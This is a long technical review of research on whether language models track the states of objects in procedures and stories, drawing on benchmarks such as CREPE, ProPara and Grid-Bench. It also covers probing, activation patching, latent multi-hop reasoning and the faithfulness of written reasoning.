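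They conclude that entity states clearly improve performance, but as with Codex, most of the improvement on the development set disappeared on the test set, where it was less than .01. The scores without states are also well below the .470 and .462 that ChatGPT got when it answered yes or no at each step. Asking directly for the change therefore didn't help this model, which counts against the idea that directness explains the code prompt's advantage.

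Errors in the predicted states may have limited the benefit. In a sample of 20 OpenPI procedures, a third of the changes that gpt-3.5-turbo predicted did not happen. It found 303 real changes and missed 218.

Choosing the most important entities was meant to remove distractions, and it made the experiment about 14% cheaper. But the model rated each entity by its importance to the procedure, and a hypothetical event can depend on something the procedure barely needs. Conversely, dirt is central to washing sneakers but irrelevant to whether feet get wet. Even the model's ratings of importance to a single step correlated at only .40 with a human annotator's, compared with .58 between two annotators. A better filter would select entities by their importance to the event.

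One printed example shows how the method can work. A person enters a dark room on a windy night, hangs a lit torch near the window and then opens the window. When asked directly how likely she is to see what is in the room, gpt-3.5-turbo answered 5 out of 5 and mentioned natural light. When the researchers first had it describe what happens to the window, the wind and the flames, it answered 3 and still predicted some light from outside.

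CREPE scores for newer models are hard to find, and those for Codex and gpt-3.5-turbo don't show what models can do in 2026. Work on more abstract problems suggests that writing out states can help a great deal, at least when each state depends on the previous one. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), each event rearranges five items and the model has to give the final arrangement. After two events, Qwen3.8-27B was right in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 when it wrote out the intermediate steps. In further tests with the steps written out, it made no mistakes on sequences of up to 32 events.

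Without visible reasoning, the model usually copied the latest event as the new state. This fails when events combine, but it often works for household procedures. For example, sneakers are wet after a rinse, whatever happened before. Writing out states could therefore help much less on CREPE.

### Running the comparison today

A new experiment should keep the model, the examples and the answer format the same, and change only the states. At least four conditions are necessary. For the sneakers, which start dry, they look like this:

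| Condition | After removing the laces | After rinsing | Labels that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No states | – | – | equally likely, more likely |
| Predicted states | the model decides | the model decides | depends on its states |
| Gold states | dry | wet | equally likely, more likely |
| Wrong states | wet | wet | more likely, equally likely |

1. Write new procedures, because CREPE's answers have been public since 2023. Keep some aside until the prompts are final.
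2. Run the condition without states twice if the model allows it, once with reasoning switched off and once with it on. A model that reasons before answering may work out the states anyway, and switching this off isn't always possible. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, GPT-6 Luna still generated reasoning tokens.
3. Collect the predicted states in a separate request that doesn't mention the event. Otherwise the model can decide on the event first and then write a state to match. Since it won't know which attribute matters, it should list several, and the experimenter should pass on all of them.
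4. Give the gold states as values at every step, including steps where nothing changes, and mix in true states of other attributes, such as whether the laces are on. Then the mere presence of a state no longer gives away the answer. A further version could name only the relevant attribute and leave the model to work out its values, which would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing where to look.
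5. Create the wrong states by moving a change to a different step, as in the table. Tell the model to treat the states as correct, because it would otherwise be reasonable to trust the word "rinse" over a claim that the shoes were already wet.
6. Repeat everything with a code prompt and a text prompt that contain the same information and ask for the same labels.

A test that gives the model wrong entity states should score its predictions against both the original labels and the labels that follow from the altered states. If a model scores .85 on the original labels and .30 on the altered ones, it is relying on the steps and ignoring the states, so any benefit it seemed to get from gold states must have another explanation. If the scores are reversed, the model is using the states it receives, though it may not rely on states it writes itself.

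If gold states don't help, the reason depends on the model's score without them. A model that scores .35 probably can't infer the event from the state, or isn't reading the states, while one that scores .85 may already be working out the states correctly. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can test the second hop, from state to event, without a procedure, for example by asking whether wearing wet sneakers makes feet wet.

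Each condition should have separate scores for detecting changes and for predicting their direction, with a margin of error estimated by repeatedly resampling whole procedures. Predicted states are worth including if they improve the score on held-out procedures. On CREPE's test set, predicted states improved neither Codex's score nor gpt-3.5-turbo's by more than .035.

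## Measuring entity-state tracking on its own

A model that predicts that wearing freshly rinsed sneakers won't make anyone's feet wet may have failed to infer that the rinse made the sneakers wet, or it may have inferred this but failed to connect wet shoes with wet feet. CREPE's event scores don't distinguish these errors because they count only the final answer.

Correct answers can hide mistakes too. Suppose a state has two possible values. A model gets the state right with probability a and, whichever state it has in mind, draws the right conclusion from it with probability b. Its accuracy on events is then

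e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

where the last term covers the cases in which two mistakes cancel out. An event accuracy of .80 could come from perfect tracking and b = .80, from perfect inference and a = .80, or from a = .90 and b = .875. Measuring a separately settles which, provided the two kinds of mistake are independent.

### Where things are, and whether they exist

ProPara, the source of WIQA's paragraphs, was the first dataset to combine natural text about a changing world with a full annotation of entity states. For *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (2018), Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues had crowdworkers write paragraphs answering prompts such as what happens during photosynthesis. Annotators then recorded whether each entity existed after each step and where it was, making about 81,000 annotations. The dataset leaves out other attributes, such as temperature or wetness.

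Models have to answer three kinds of question about each entity. The table gives the percentage that the best model of 2018 answered correctly, with an estimate of the best that people can do:

| Question | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Is it created, destroyed or moved? | 63.0 | 91.7 |
| At which step? | 36.4 | 87.7 |
| Where, or from where to where? | 35.9 | 63.0 |

Always giving the most common answer gets 51% on the first question, so the model's 63% is only 12 points better than that. The human figures come from whichever of five annotators agreed best with the others on each paragraph. Even these annotators matched only 63% of the locations, partly because several answers can be reasonable, such as "leaf" and "plant" for sugar that forms in a leaf.

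Two systems were compared that differ in how they handle things a sentence doesn't mention. One read each sentence separately and then assumed that everything stayed as it was unless a sentence changed it. This is a simple answer to the frame problem, and it scored 34% overall. The other read the whole paragraph at every step and scored 45%. In about 30% of cases, the sentence describing a change doesn't name the new location, so a system that reads one sentence at a time can't find it. The sentence-by-sentence system also didn't infer that light, water and carbon dioxide are used up when they "combine", so it predicted that all three stayed in the leaf.

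Because a single score can hide such differences, *The Role of Semantic Parsing in Understanding Procedural Text* divides ProPara's decisions by what a model needs to make them. Only 105 of the 392 decisions about actions in the test set are "local". The rest depend on other parts of the paragraph or on ambiguous sentences, such as one in which oxygen is consumed while carbon dioxide forms.

### Objects in boxes

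Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, wanted a test that a model could pass only by tracking entity states. They first reexamined an earlier result from Li, Nye and Andreas, who had trained a small classifier to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's internal activations. The classifier was right about 76% of the time. However, an instruction affected at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the states were the same as at the start. In another 24.9% of cases, a beaker that was filled at first was now empty, which an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" is enough to show. The classifier got 86.8% of both kinds of easy case right, taken together, and 3.1% of the remaining cases.

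Their own task has seven boxes, each holding up to three objects from a set of a hundred ordinary ones. A random series of 12 operations puts objects in, takes them out or moves them. After each operation, the model has to complete a sentence about what a box contains, and its answer counts only if it lists every object in the box and no others. Because the contents are random, knowing where objects such as books usually go doesn't help. Any operation that empties a box names what was in it.

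Kim and Schuster sorted the scores by how many operations had affected the box in question. This matters because a combined score can hide large differences. In later results, Llama 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 28.7% overall, but it was right 97.9% of the time about boxes that nothing had happened to and 4.3% of the time about the others.

GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. Text-davinci-003, one of the models that did poorly on CREPE, was still right in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. It did worse when operations relied on context, as in "move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", and its accuracy fell close to that of random guessing as the number of operations grew. Recipes contain many such instructions ("add the mixture to the pan"), so the version that names every object is probably too easy in this respect.

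### Training on code

In Kim and Schuster's comparison, every GPT model trained on large amounts of code tracked objects better than the models trained mainly on text. One of the code-trained models, Codex, had no training on human feedback, so feedback can't explain the difference. But OpenAI had published little about how else the models differed.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with open models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version with further training on code:

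| Base model | Size (parameters) | Effect of further training on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | small |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | clear improvement |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | clear improvement |
| DeepSeek | 7 billion | clear improvement |
| Gemma | 8 billion | small |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

The amount of code may explain why DeepSeek benefited at a size where Llama 2 hardly did. DeepSeek's code version was trained on 2 trillion additional tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 500 billion for Llama 2's. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, was right 64.9% of the time about boxes affected by at least one operation.

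The usual explanation is that a programmer has to know what value each variable holds at each line, so training on code gives a model practice in tracking states. The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the code versions did better just because they had more training. Further training on mathematics produced no consistent improvement, which is some evidence against this, but some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets.

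The boxes task is written in English, so the benefit of training on code doesn't depend on presenting the problem as code.

### How the phrasing changed the verdict

An object's location is convenient to test, but it seldom determines outcomes such as whether feet get wet or hands get burnt. *EVENTS REALM* (Spiliopoulou, Pagnoni et al., 2022) examines physical attributes such as size, temperature and whether something is broken. One of its two datasets, PiGLET, comes from a simulated home in which a robot does things like throwing a mug on the ground.

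The PiGLET paper concluded that a model needs to interact with a simulated world to learn what actions do. Its model, trained this way, predicted an object's full new state correctly 81.1% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the language model T5. Spiliopoulou and colleagues later described the situation to T5 in plain English, listed the attributes, and had it name those that changed. T5 reached an F1 of 94.1 on this version of the task, compared with 94.4 for the PiGLET model.

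The phrasing was only one reason the gap disappeared. Naming which attributes change is easier than giving all their new values, and success was also measured differently. A simple classifier based on short word sequences scored 87.9, so this version of PiGLET requires little reasoning.

The second dataset, OpenPI, gives cleaner evidence, because there the researchers varied the question while keeping the model and the scoring the same. They fine-tuned T5 on 51 attributes and then tested it on those and on 41 new ones:

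| Attributes in each question during training | F1, familiar attributes | F1, new attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 42.0 | 18.2 |
| All 51 | 51.4 | 2.2 |
| Random groups | 51.4 | 19.3 |

When every question listed the same 51 attributes, T5 could learn to ignore the list, and it went on naming the old attributes when the list changed. Questions that listed random groups of attributes gave the same score on familiar attributes and a much better one on new ones. Testing only the first format would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model can't generalise.

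Gaps in the annotations also made the models look worse than they were. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked the errors that T5 made on new attributes after training on random groups, 41.5% were correct answers that no annotator had written down. In most of the remaining cases, T5 had failed to name any change.

### Short stories, people and small models

None of these studies tested people and models on the same items under matched conditions. Kim and Schuster remarked that they personally had no trouble with the boxes when the text was in front of them, but they didn't run an experiment. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, recruited 48 people and gave them short stories about somebody tidying a room. The stories have five levels of complexity:

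| Level | Objects | Places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3, with interleaved moves | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |

In a typical level-4 story, a woman puts a pen in a box, notices a scarf in a basket, moves it to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box. The question is where one of the three things ended up. People saw only levels 1 to 4 because a pilot study showed that level 4 was already hard for them. They had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

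People named the correct place 75.3% of the time and chose the correct continuation of the story from two options 79.3% of the time. Their accuracy in naming the place fell from 87.2% at level 1 to 65.0% at level 4. Accuracy did not clearly depend on how recently the story had mentioned the object, so the decline probably came from the number of things to track.

For models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the continuations instead of asking for a choice. A model passed if it gave a higher probability to the continuation in which the character takes the object from the right place. On this measure, the open Pythia models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and had already reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were close to perfect at every level in both formats.

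Drożdż and Heilbron tested whether models were relying on where keys and wallets usually go by replacing the objects' names with invented words such as "gallel" or with absurd substitutes such as "volcano" or "happiness". Accuracy stayed within three points of its original level.

The result for small models holds only for choosing between two continuations, where guessing gets 50%. When they had to name the place, the Pythia models did no better than chance, probably because they hadn't learned to answer questions. Some items can also be solved without tracking the object. In the printed level-1 example, a photo goes into a bag. The right continuation has the character take it from the bag and put it in a drawer, while the wrong one has her take it from a drawer and put it in a box. A model that merely gives higher probability to words already in the story would choose correctly, because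 the bag is the only one of these places the story has mentioned. The invented words don't remove this cue, because they replace the objects, not the places. Harder items can contain it too, as in a printed level-4 example where the wrong continuation has the character take a pen from a basket that the story never mentions.

The human scores also need careful interpretation. People missed about one in eight questions at level 1, where the story states the object's location, which suggests lapses of attention. But the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which raises the average. People also had to remember the story, whereas a model has the full text available while answering. "Exceeds human performance" is therefore true of people reading quickly, but doesn't apply to someone who can reread a recipe while following it.

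Earlier studies found that entity tracking required large models and specialised code training. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest this was because moving objects between numbered boxes resembles running a program. That seems plausible, but their experiment can't show that tracking develops without code, because the two model families they studied closely, Pythia and OLMo 2, were both trained on some code.

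### Whole grids

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. A model receives a grid of about 250 numbered cells, the rules for changing it and a list of events, and has to return the complete final grid. A simulator carries out the same events to provide the correct value of every cell. The eight families of events include recolouring a connected region and sliding objects until they hit an obstacle. The grids have two, three or four dimensions.

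Six models took the test without tools, so they couldn't write a program and run it. The best was GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Events | Completely correct grids, out of 192 | Share | Share expected if each event succeeded 95.3% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 95% | 95% |
| 8 | 145 | 76% | 68% |
| 16 | 87 | 45% | 46% |
| 32 | 57 | 30% | 21% |
| 64 | 25 | 13% | 5% |

The last column, which isn't from the paper, shows the scores we would expect if the model made an uncorrected mistake on about one event in twenty, however long the history. Overall, the actual scores fall no more steeply than this, so the low score after 64 events doesn't imply that the model makes mistakes more often on long histories. But scores differ greatly between families. Of the 25 grids that GPT-5.6 Sol got right after 64 events, 24 came from two families, recolouring regions and merging numbers along a line.

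### Exact match and cell accuracy

The share of completely correct grids is the exact-match score. One wrong cell makes a grid count as wrong, just as 200 would. Cell accuracy is instead the average share of correct cells:

cell accuracy = average of (1 − wrong cells / all cells)

With this many cells, exact match is much stricter than cell accuracy. A model that got each of 256 cells right 99% of the time, independently, would have a cell accuracy of 99% but an exact-match score of only .99²⁵⁶ ≈ 8%.

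GPT-5.6 Sol's cell accuracy after 64 events was 81.6%, while copying the starting grid would have scored 51.0%, because many cells end up with the value they started with. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore kept track of a good deal, while MiniMax M2.5, at 52.4%, was barely better than copying. Models with similar exact-match scores can also differ greatly in how many cells they get wrong on the other grids. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 had 33 perfect grids and MiniMax M2.5 had 31, but on the grids that both got wrong, Kimi K2.5 typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax M2.5 had 67.

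Cell accuracy can be misleading because it leaves out answers that aren't valid grids. Claude 5 Sonnet scored 90.5% after 64 events, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it returned a valid grid in only 58 of 192 cases. Exact match counts the other 134 as failures. Readers need both scores and the number of valid answers.

### Why one test shows near-perfect tracking and the other shows failure

Llama 3.3, from 2024, is close to perfect on the stories, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol fails on most long grid problems. The tests must therefore differ in difficulty, and they do so in several ways:

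| | Stories | Boxes | Grid-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things to follow | 1 to 4 objects | 7 boxes with up to 3 objects each | 252 or 256 cells |
| State the model is scored on | one object's place | the full contents of a box | every cell |
| Length of history | 1 to 4 moves | up to 12 operations | up to 64 events |
| One small mistake costs | nothing, unless it concerns the object in question | that box | the whole grid |

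The last row may be the main reason the scores differ. A model that gets any single fact right 99% of the time would score 99% on questions about one object but about 8% on whole grids.

With no events, every model reproduced the starting grid at least 188 times out of 192, so writing out 250 values is not a problem in itself. The models have trouble when the values change, and a single grid event can change many. In one family, an event recalculates a connected region from the neighbouring cells. The two-dimensional version changes eight cells per event on average, which adds up to more than 400 changes in a history of 64 events, far more than 64 steps of a recipe would make.

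This explanation rests on comparing different models on different tests. A direct check would be to give one model the same histories and ask it for a single cell, then a row, then the whole grid.

### Where everyday procedures fall

Procedures in CREPE have six or seven short steps, and a hypothetical event usually depends on one attribute of one thing, which makes them similar to the stories. A household step may change many things (OpenPI's annotators recorded about seven changes per step), but nearly all of them are irrelevant to whether someone's feet are wet. Tracking states that the text makes explicit is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for current large models in an ordinary recipe. Tracking becomes harder if the model has to list every state after every step before it sees the event, because the list then has dozens of entries and more chances for error.

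The stories, boxes and grids are also easier than a recipe because the text always gives the change. "Move the scarf to the drawer" gives the scarf's new location, and Grid-Bench supplies a rule for every event. Drożdż and Heilbron limited their stories to changes of place because these have a single clear answer. Kim and Schuster chose box contents so that models could not guess them from general knowledge, but this leaves out the knowledge a cook relies on, such as that rinsing uses water.

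Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 100 errors by their better system on ProPara and found that 37 involved something whose creation or destruction was only implied in the text. In one paragraph, fuel goes into a generator, which produces electricity, but the text doesn't state that the fuel is used up. In another, a buried body decomposes, and the reader has to infer that this exposes the bones. *Knowledge-Aware Procedural Text Understanding with Multi-Stage Training* (2020) used ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, to fill such gaps and outscored earlier systems on ProPara. Spiliopoulou and colleagues give the example of a mug that falls on the floor. Whether it breaks depends on what the mug and the floor are made of, which the sentence doesn't mention.

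Invented words can't help here. A model can follow a "gallel" from bag to box, but it can't know whether a gallel gets wet, melts or breaks. To test this part of the first hop, a writer needs familiar objects and steps whose effects go unstated, together with variants in which the usual effect doesn't occur:

| Steps | State of the sneakers | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rinse the sneakers. They are now wet. | wet | read the state |
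| Rinse the sneakers. | wet | supply the effect |
| Seal the sneakers in a plastic bag. Rinse the bag. | dry | supply the effect and combine it with the earlier step |

A model that gets only the first version right lacks the everyday knowledge. One that gets the first two right but answers "wet" to the third may be linking the word "rinse" with wetness without following what happened to the sneakers.

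## Checking whether a model computes and uses the intermediate states

A model may infer wet feet directly from "rinse", and its answer would be the same as if it had first inferred that the sneakers are wet.

Researchers look for the unstated intermediate state in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) and in the reasoning it writes before answering. Finding the state in either place doesn't show that the model uses it to answer. A stronger test is to change the state and check whether the answer changes.

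### Reading a state from the activations

Language models process the tokens of a text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own activation, a list of often thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a fact from such a list. Building one for wetness takes four steps:

1. Write many procedures in which something ends up wet or dry, with varied objects and steps.
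2. Run the language model on each one and save the activation at a chosen token and layer.
3. Train the probe to predict "wet" or "dry" from the saved numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. Test the probe on new procedures.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations correlate with wetness. The probe may have found a representation of wetness, or only traces of words like "rinse" and "soak". Even if the model does represent wetness, it may not use that representation to answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that in studies of questions that combine two facts, models often retrieved the linking fact correctly but did not use it in their later layers.

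### Changing a state inside the model

An activation intervention changes the numbers while the model is running. One method, activation patching, needs two versions of a text that differ in a single fact. The researcher runs both, copies some activations from the first into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards that of the first. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, express the result as a fraction:

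R = (x_patched − x_second) / (x_first − x_second)

Here x is some measure of the output. Suppose one procedure has the step "rinse the sneakers" and the other has "brush the sneakers", and x is how strongly the model prefers "more likely" to "equally likely" for wet feet. If x is 4 for rinsing, −2 for brushing and 1 for brushing with the copied activations, then R = 3/6 = .5, so the copied activations account for half of the difference.

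Patching shows that something in those activations affects the answer, but not that this something is information about wetness, because the copied activations also include any trace of the word "rinse". A more selective method is to erase only the part of the activation that a probe reads. If the model then stops predicting wet feet but still answers other questions about the sneakers correctly, that is good evidence that it relied on the information the probe had found.

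Even a selective edit may not have the same effect in every context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an edit that normally pushed a model towards answering "yes". For questions about chakras, its effect in an empty prompt was the opposite of its effect in the middle of a long conversation. An edit developed on short test sentences therefore needs checking again on full procedures.

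### Box contents gathered at the end

Tang and colleagues used probes and interventions on the boxes task, in which the model completes a sentence about what one of seven boxes contains. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B and repeated parts of the work on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

If a model kept a running record of every box, that record should be readable at the last word before its answer. The researchers trained two sets of 100 probes on the activations at this word, with one probe per object in each set. Probes in the first set had to name the box that held the object, or answer that no box did. Those in the second only had to determine whether the object was in the box that the question was about. For the objects mentioned in the text, CodeLlama's results were:

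| What the probe has to determine | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box the object is in | below .3 | about .12 |
| Whether it is in the box in question | about .9 | .5 |

Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. This is Tang and colleagues' main evidence for their conclusion that models gather the relevant information at the end instead of keeping a running record.

With seven boxes, only about one in seven of the mentioned objects is in any given box, so a probe that always answered "no" would score about .86, only slightly below the reported .9. Two more informative figures are that the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and that 57% of the objects they reported were correct. When the researchers probed the box numbers in the earlier instructions for the contents at that point, the probes found 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their reports were correct. The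 contents are therefore much easier to read after the question than before it. Failure to read them earlier is weaker evidence than success, because the model could store them in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

A model could also process the instructions only after the question appears, working through them in order from one layer to the next. In that case, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues found both in about the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the instructions in parallel.

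They also traced how CodeLlama finds an object that someone has put in a box. At the end of the text, the model goes back to the earlier mention of that box number, retrieves the position of the object mentioned with it, and copies the object's name into the answer. This lookup doesn't require the model to have updated any intermediate states as it read.

### A removal tag that ignores the box

Lookup alone would also return objects that were later removed. To see how CodeLlama avoids this, the researchers compared the scores it gave to possible next words with and without a removal instruction. The instruction raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell in the ranking. The same happened to a lesser degree when the instruction concerned a box other than the one in the question.

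CodeLlama relied on a "removed" tag attached to the object, whichever box it had left. Erasing the removal signal at the object's name made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. Probing alone could have suggested that the model records which object left which box, because a probe could read the removal at both places.

The original test could not have revealed this because each object appears in only one box, so treating a removed object as gone from the world always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new kinds of item, 300 of each, that a model with such a tag should get wrong. The failure rate is how often the model wrongly left the object out. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the tag at a single layer made the model include the object.

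| Item | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

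Impressively, a finding about activations predicted errors nobody had tested for. The second item is the clearest error, since any reader would see that the other pill is still there. The first is more debatable, because someone told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it might reasonably assume that the speaker had mixed up the boxes.

The repair fixes only some of the failures, and the rates are for whichever layer worked best. For CodeLlama and the misplaced hat, the repair would reduce failures from 84% to about 29%. The third item also requires the model to recognise that the peach went into Box 0 after leaving Box 1, and Tang and colleagues suggest that erasing a tag can't supply that order. Llama's repair rate on that item means little because it is based on only about three failures (1% of 300 items).

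Llama's 1% also shows that a larger model can get the order right. In an equivalent household procedure, where someone takes the laces out of the sneakers and later puts them back, CodeLlama might treat the laces as gone, but Llama probably would not.

The models also did poorly on the task in the format used for most of the analysis. Even when the box wasn't empty, CodeLlama gave its complete contents in at most 29% of cases. After one change to the box, Llama was right 91% of the time when its prompt included two solved examples, but only 29% of the time without them, and the researchers probed it without them. To limit the problem, they ran many of the analyses only on items where the first object in the model's answer was correct. Even so, a model that solves the task reliably might work differently.

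### When the decoder does the tracking

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, November 2026) seems to show the opposite, that a complete record of the world can be read from a model's activations. Liu used simple stories in which four people carry three objects between six rooms. If Mary picks up a football and goes to the kitchen, for example, the football is now in the kitchen, although this is never stated. Liu ran the stories through Qwen2.5-7B, saved the activation at the end of each sentence and tried to recover each object's location at every point.

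A linear probe got 42.0% of the locations right. Liu then built a more structured decoder that predicted where each person was and who held each object, and could carry these facts from one sentence to the next. A fixed rule then placed each object with its holder, or left it where it was if nobody held it. This decoder got 98.1% of locations right and recovered 82.8% of the stories without a mistake.

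However, in a control, Liu gave the decoder only the numbers that represent each sentence's words before the language model processes them, and the decoder scored 98.5%. "Mary went to the kitchen" already gives Mary's new location, and the decoder could remember it until she moved again. A high score therefore isn't evidence that Qwen keeps track of the football.

Results from simpler decoders agree fairly well with those of Tang and colleagues. A small network that read people's locations from one activation at a time, without carrying information from one to the next, was right only 50.9% of the time. So the apparent conflict comes mostly from how much computation the decoder does, and little from the difference between boxes and stories.

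Differences in the task better explain another conflict. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could read the state of the board from a model trained on Othello moves. Predicting each move requires the state of the board, so keeping track of it is useful throughout the game. In the boxes task, the contents matter only once the question arrives. In another study, small models trained to follow rearrangements did combine them step by step through their layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that this was unnecessary for their own models because the text names each object and its destination.

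Mouseli and Moayedi study a case where the text doesn't give the new state. Their models manage computer files that may be locked. Sometimes a message announces that a file's lock has been switched but not whether the file is now locked, so the model has to work this out from the earlier value. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B about the locks without letting it reason first, and measured how well its answers separated locked from unlocked files on a scale where 1 is perfect and .5 is chance. The score was .99 when nothing had changed since the text last gave the lock's value, and .28 when that value was out of date. A score below .5 means the model tended to give the old value. Probes on its activations also did worse, falling from .83–.97 to .47–.69.

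They also used patching to compare the model's answer about a lock with its choice of the next command. In the middle layers, the answer about the lock depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while the command depended more on the earlier history. Asking a model whether the sneakers are wet may therefore not reveal what it relies on when it predicts wet feet.

### Linking two facts without writing the link down

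A model that must answer a hypothetical-event question immediately has to complete both reasoning steps before producing its first word. The closest evidence comes from questions that combine two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The linking year, 1984, appears in neither the question nor the answer.

A correct answer to this question is weak evidence that the model found the year, because "United States" is a good guess for a question about an American actor and the two names often occur together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. A writer of procedure items could similarly avoid pairs as familiar as rinsing and wet feet.

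The results of such tests differ widely. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o learned invented facts through fine-tuning. They could not combine two of these facts without writing out intermediate steps, but could sometimes combine one with a fact they already knew. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), discussed below, tested written intermediate steps instead.

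Small models have trouble combining two facts even when both are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, mostly scored near chance (33.3%). The largest transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained unrelated text. The same models were right at least 99% of the time when the prompt gave the person's birth year directly.

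Much larger models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The questions had many possible answers, so guessing the most common one would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Gemini did best when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information but give the model more tokens to compute with. Without them, it scored 46% on two-hop questions. According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, can do roughly four or five hops without writing out its reasoning, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

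Model size and age probably explain most of the disagreement, although it also matters whether the facts come from the prompt or from training. A recipe involves both, since the steps are in the prompt but the knowledge that rinsing wets things comes from training. So if a current large model doesn't write that the sneakers are wet, that is no evidence that it skipped the first hop.

An intervention can show that a model used an intermediate state, which accuracy alone can't show. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested a model that handles both images and text by giving it the Canadian flag and asking for the region containing that country's capital. When the researchers changed only activations related to the country, the answer went from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Across 40 such questions, changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and also changing the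 capital gave them more control. A matching test for procedures would change the activations related to whether the sneakers are wet and check whether the prediction about feet changes.

### Editing what the model has written

Written reasoning is easier to change than activations. A researcher lets the model reason, changes one intermediate statement, and asks for the answer again. If the answer doesn't change as the new statement requires, the model was not relying on that statement. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it determines the answer.

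For *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue, using 7,186 problems and 12 open models. An output counted as faithful if the model stayed coherent with and without the planted argument, explaining any change of position, and if the argument changed the position taken in its reasoning or its answer. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. The faithful share ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and from 24% on programming tasks to 70% on legal ones.

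Most failures were incoherent outputs, such as reasoning that accepts the flawed argument followed by an answer that ignores it without explanation. But the 49.7% also includes some sensible behaviour. A model that points out the flaw and returns to its original answer fails under the definition, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position.

The experiment by Somov and colleagues is closer to editing an entity state. In one of their four tasks, a model reads a short Python function and writes down the value of each variable, step by step, before giving the output. The researchers then changed one value and asked for the output again. In another task, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points, and the researchers changed some of the marks. The table shows how often the final answer matched the model's own intermediate steps,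 and how often it matched the edited ones:

| Model | Code, own steps | Code, edited steps | Marking, own steps | Marking, edited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | .32 | .29 | .35 | .28 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .60 | .47 | .70 | .77 |
| Qwen3 8B | .55 | .35 | .63 | .71 |
| Qwen3 32B | .66 | .27 | .85 | .86 |
| Qwen3 235B | .74 | .17 | .83 | .83 |

On the code task, the largest Qwen model was the most consistent with its own steps and the least responsive to edits. It could apparently compute the output from the function, so it depended little on the written values. The total mark is hard to compute without adding up the individual marks, and on that task the large models usually followed the edits. The sneakers question is more like the code task, because a model can infer wet feet directly from "rinse".

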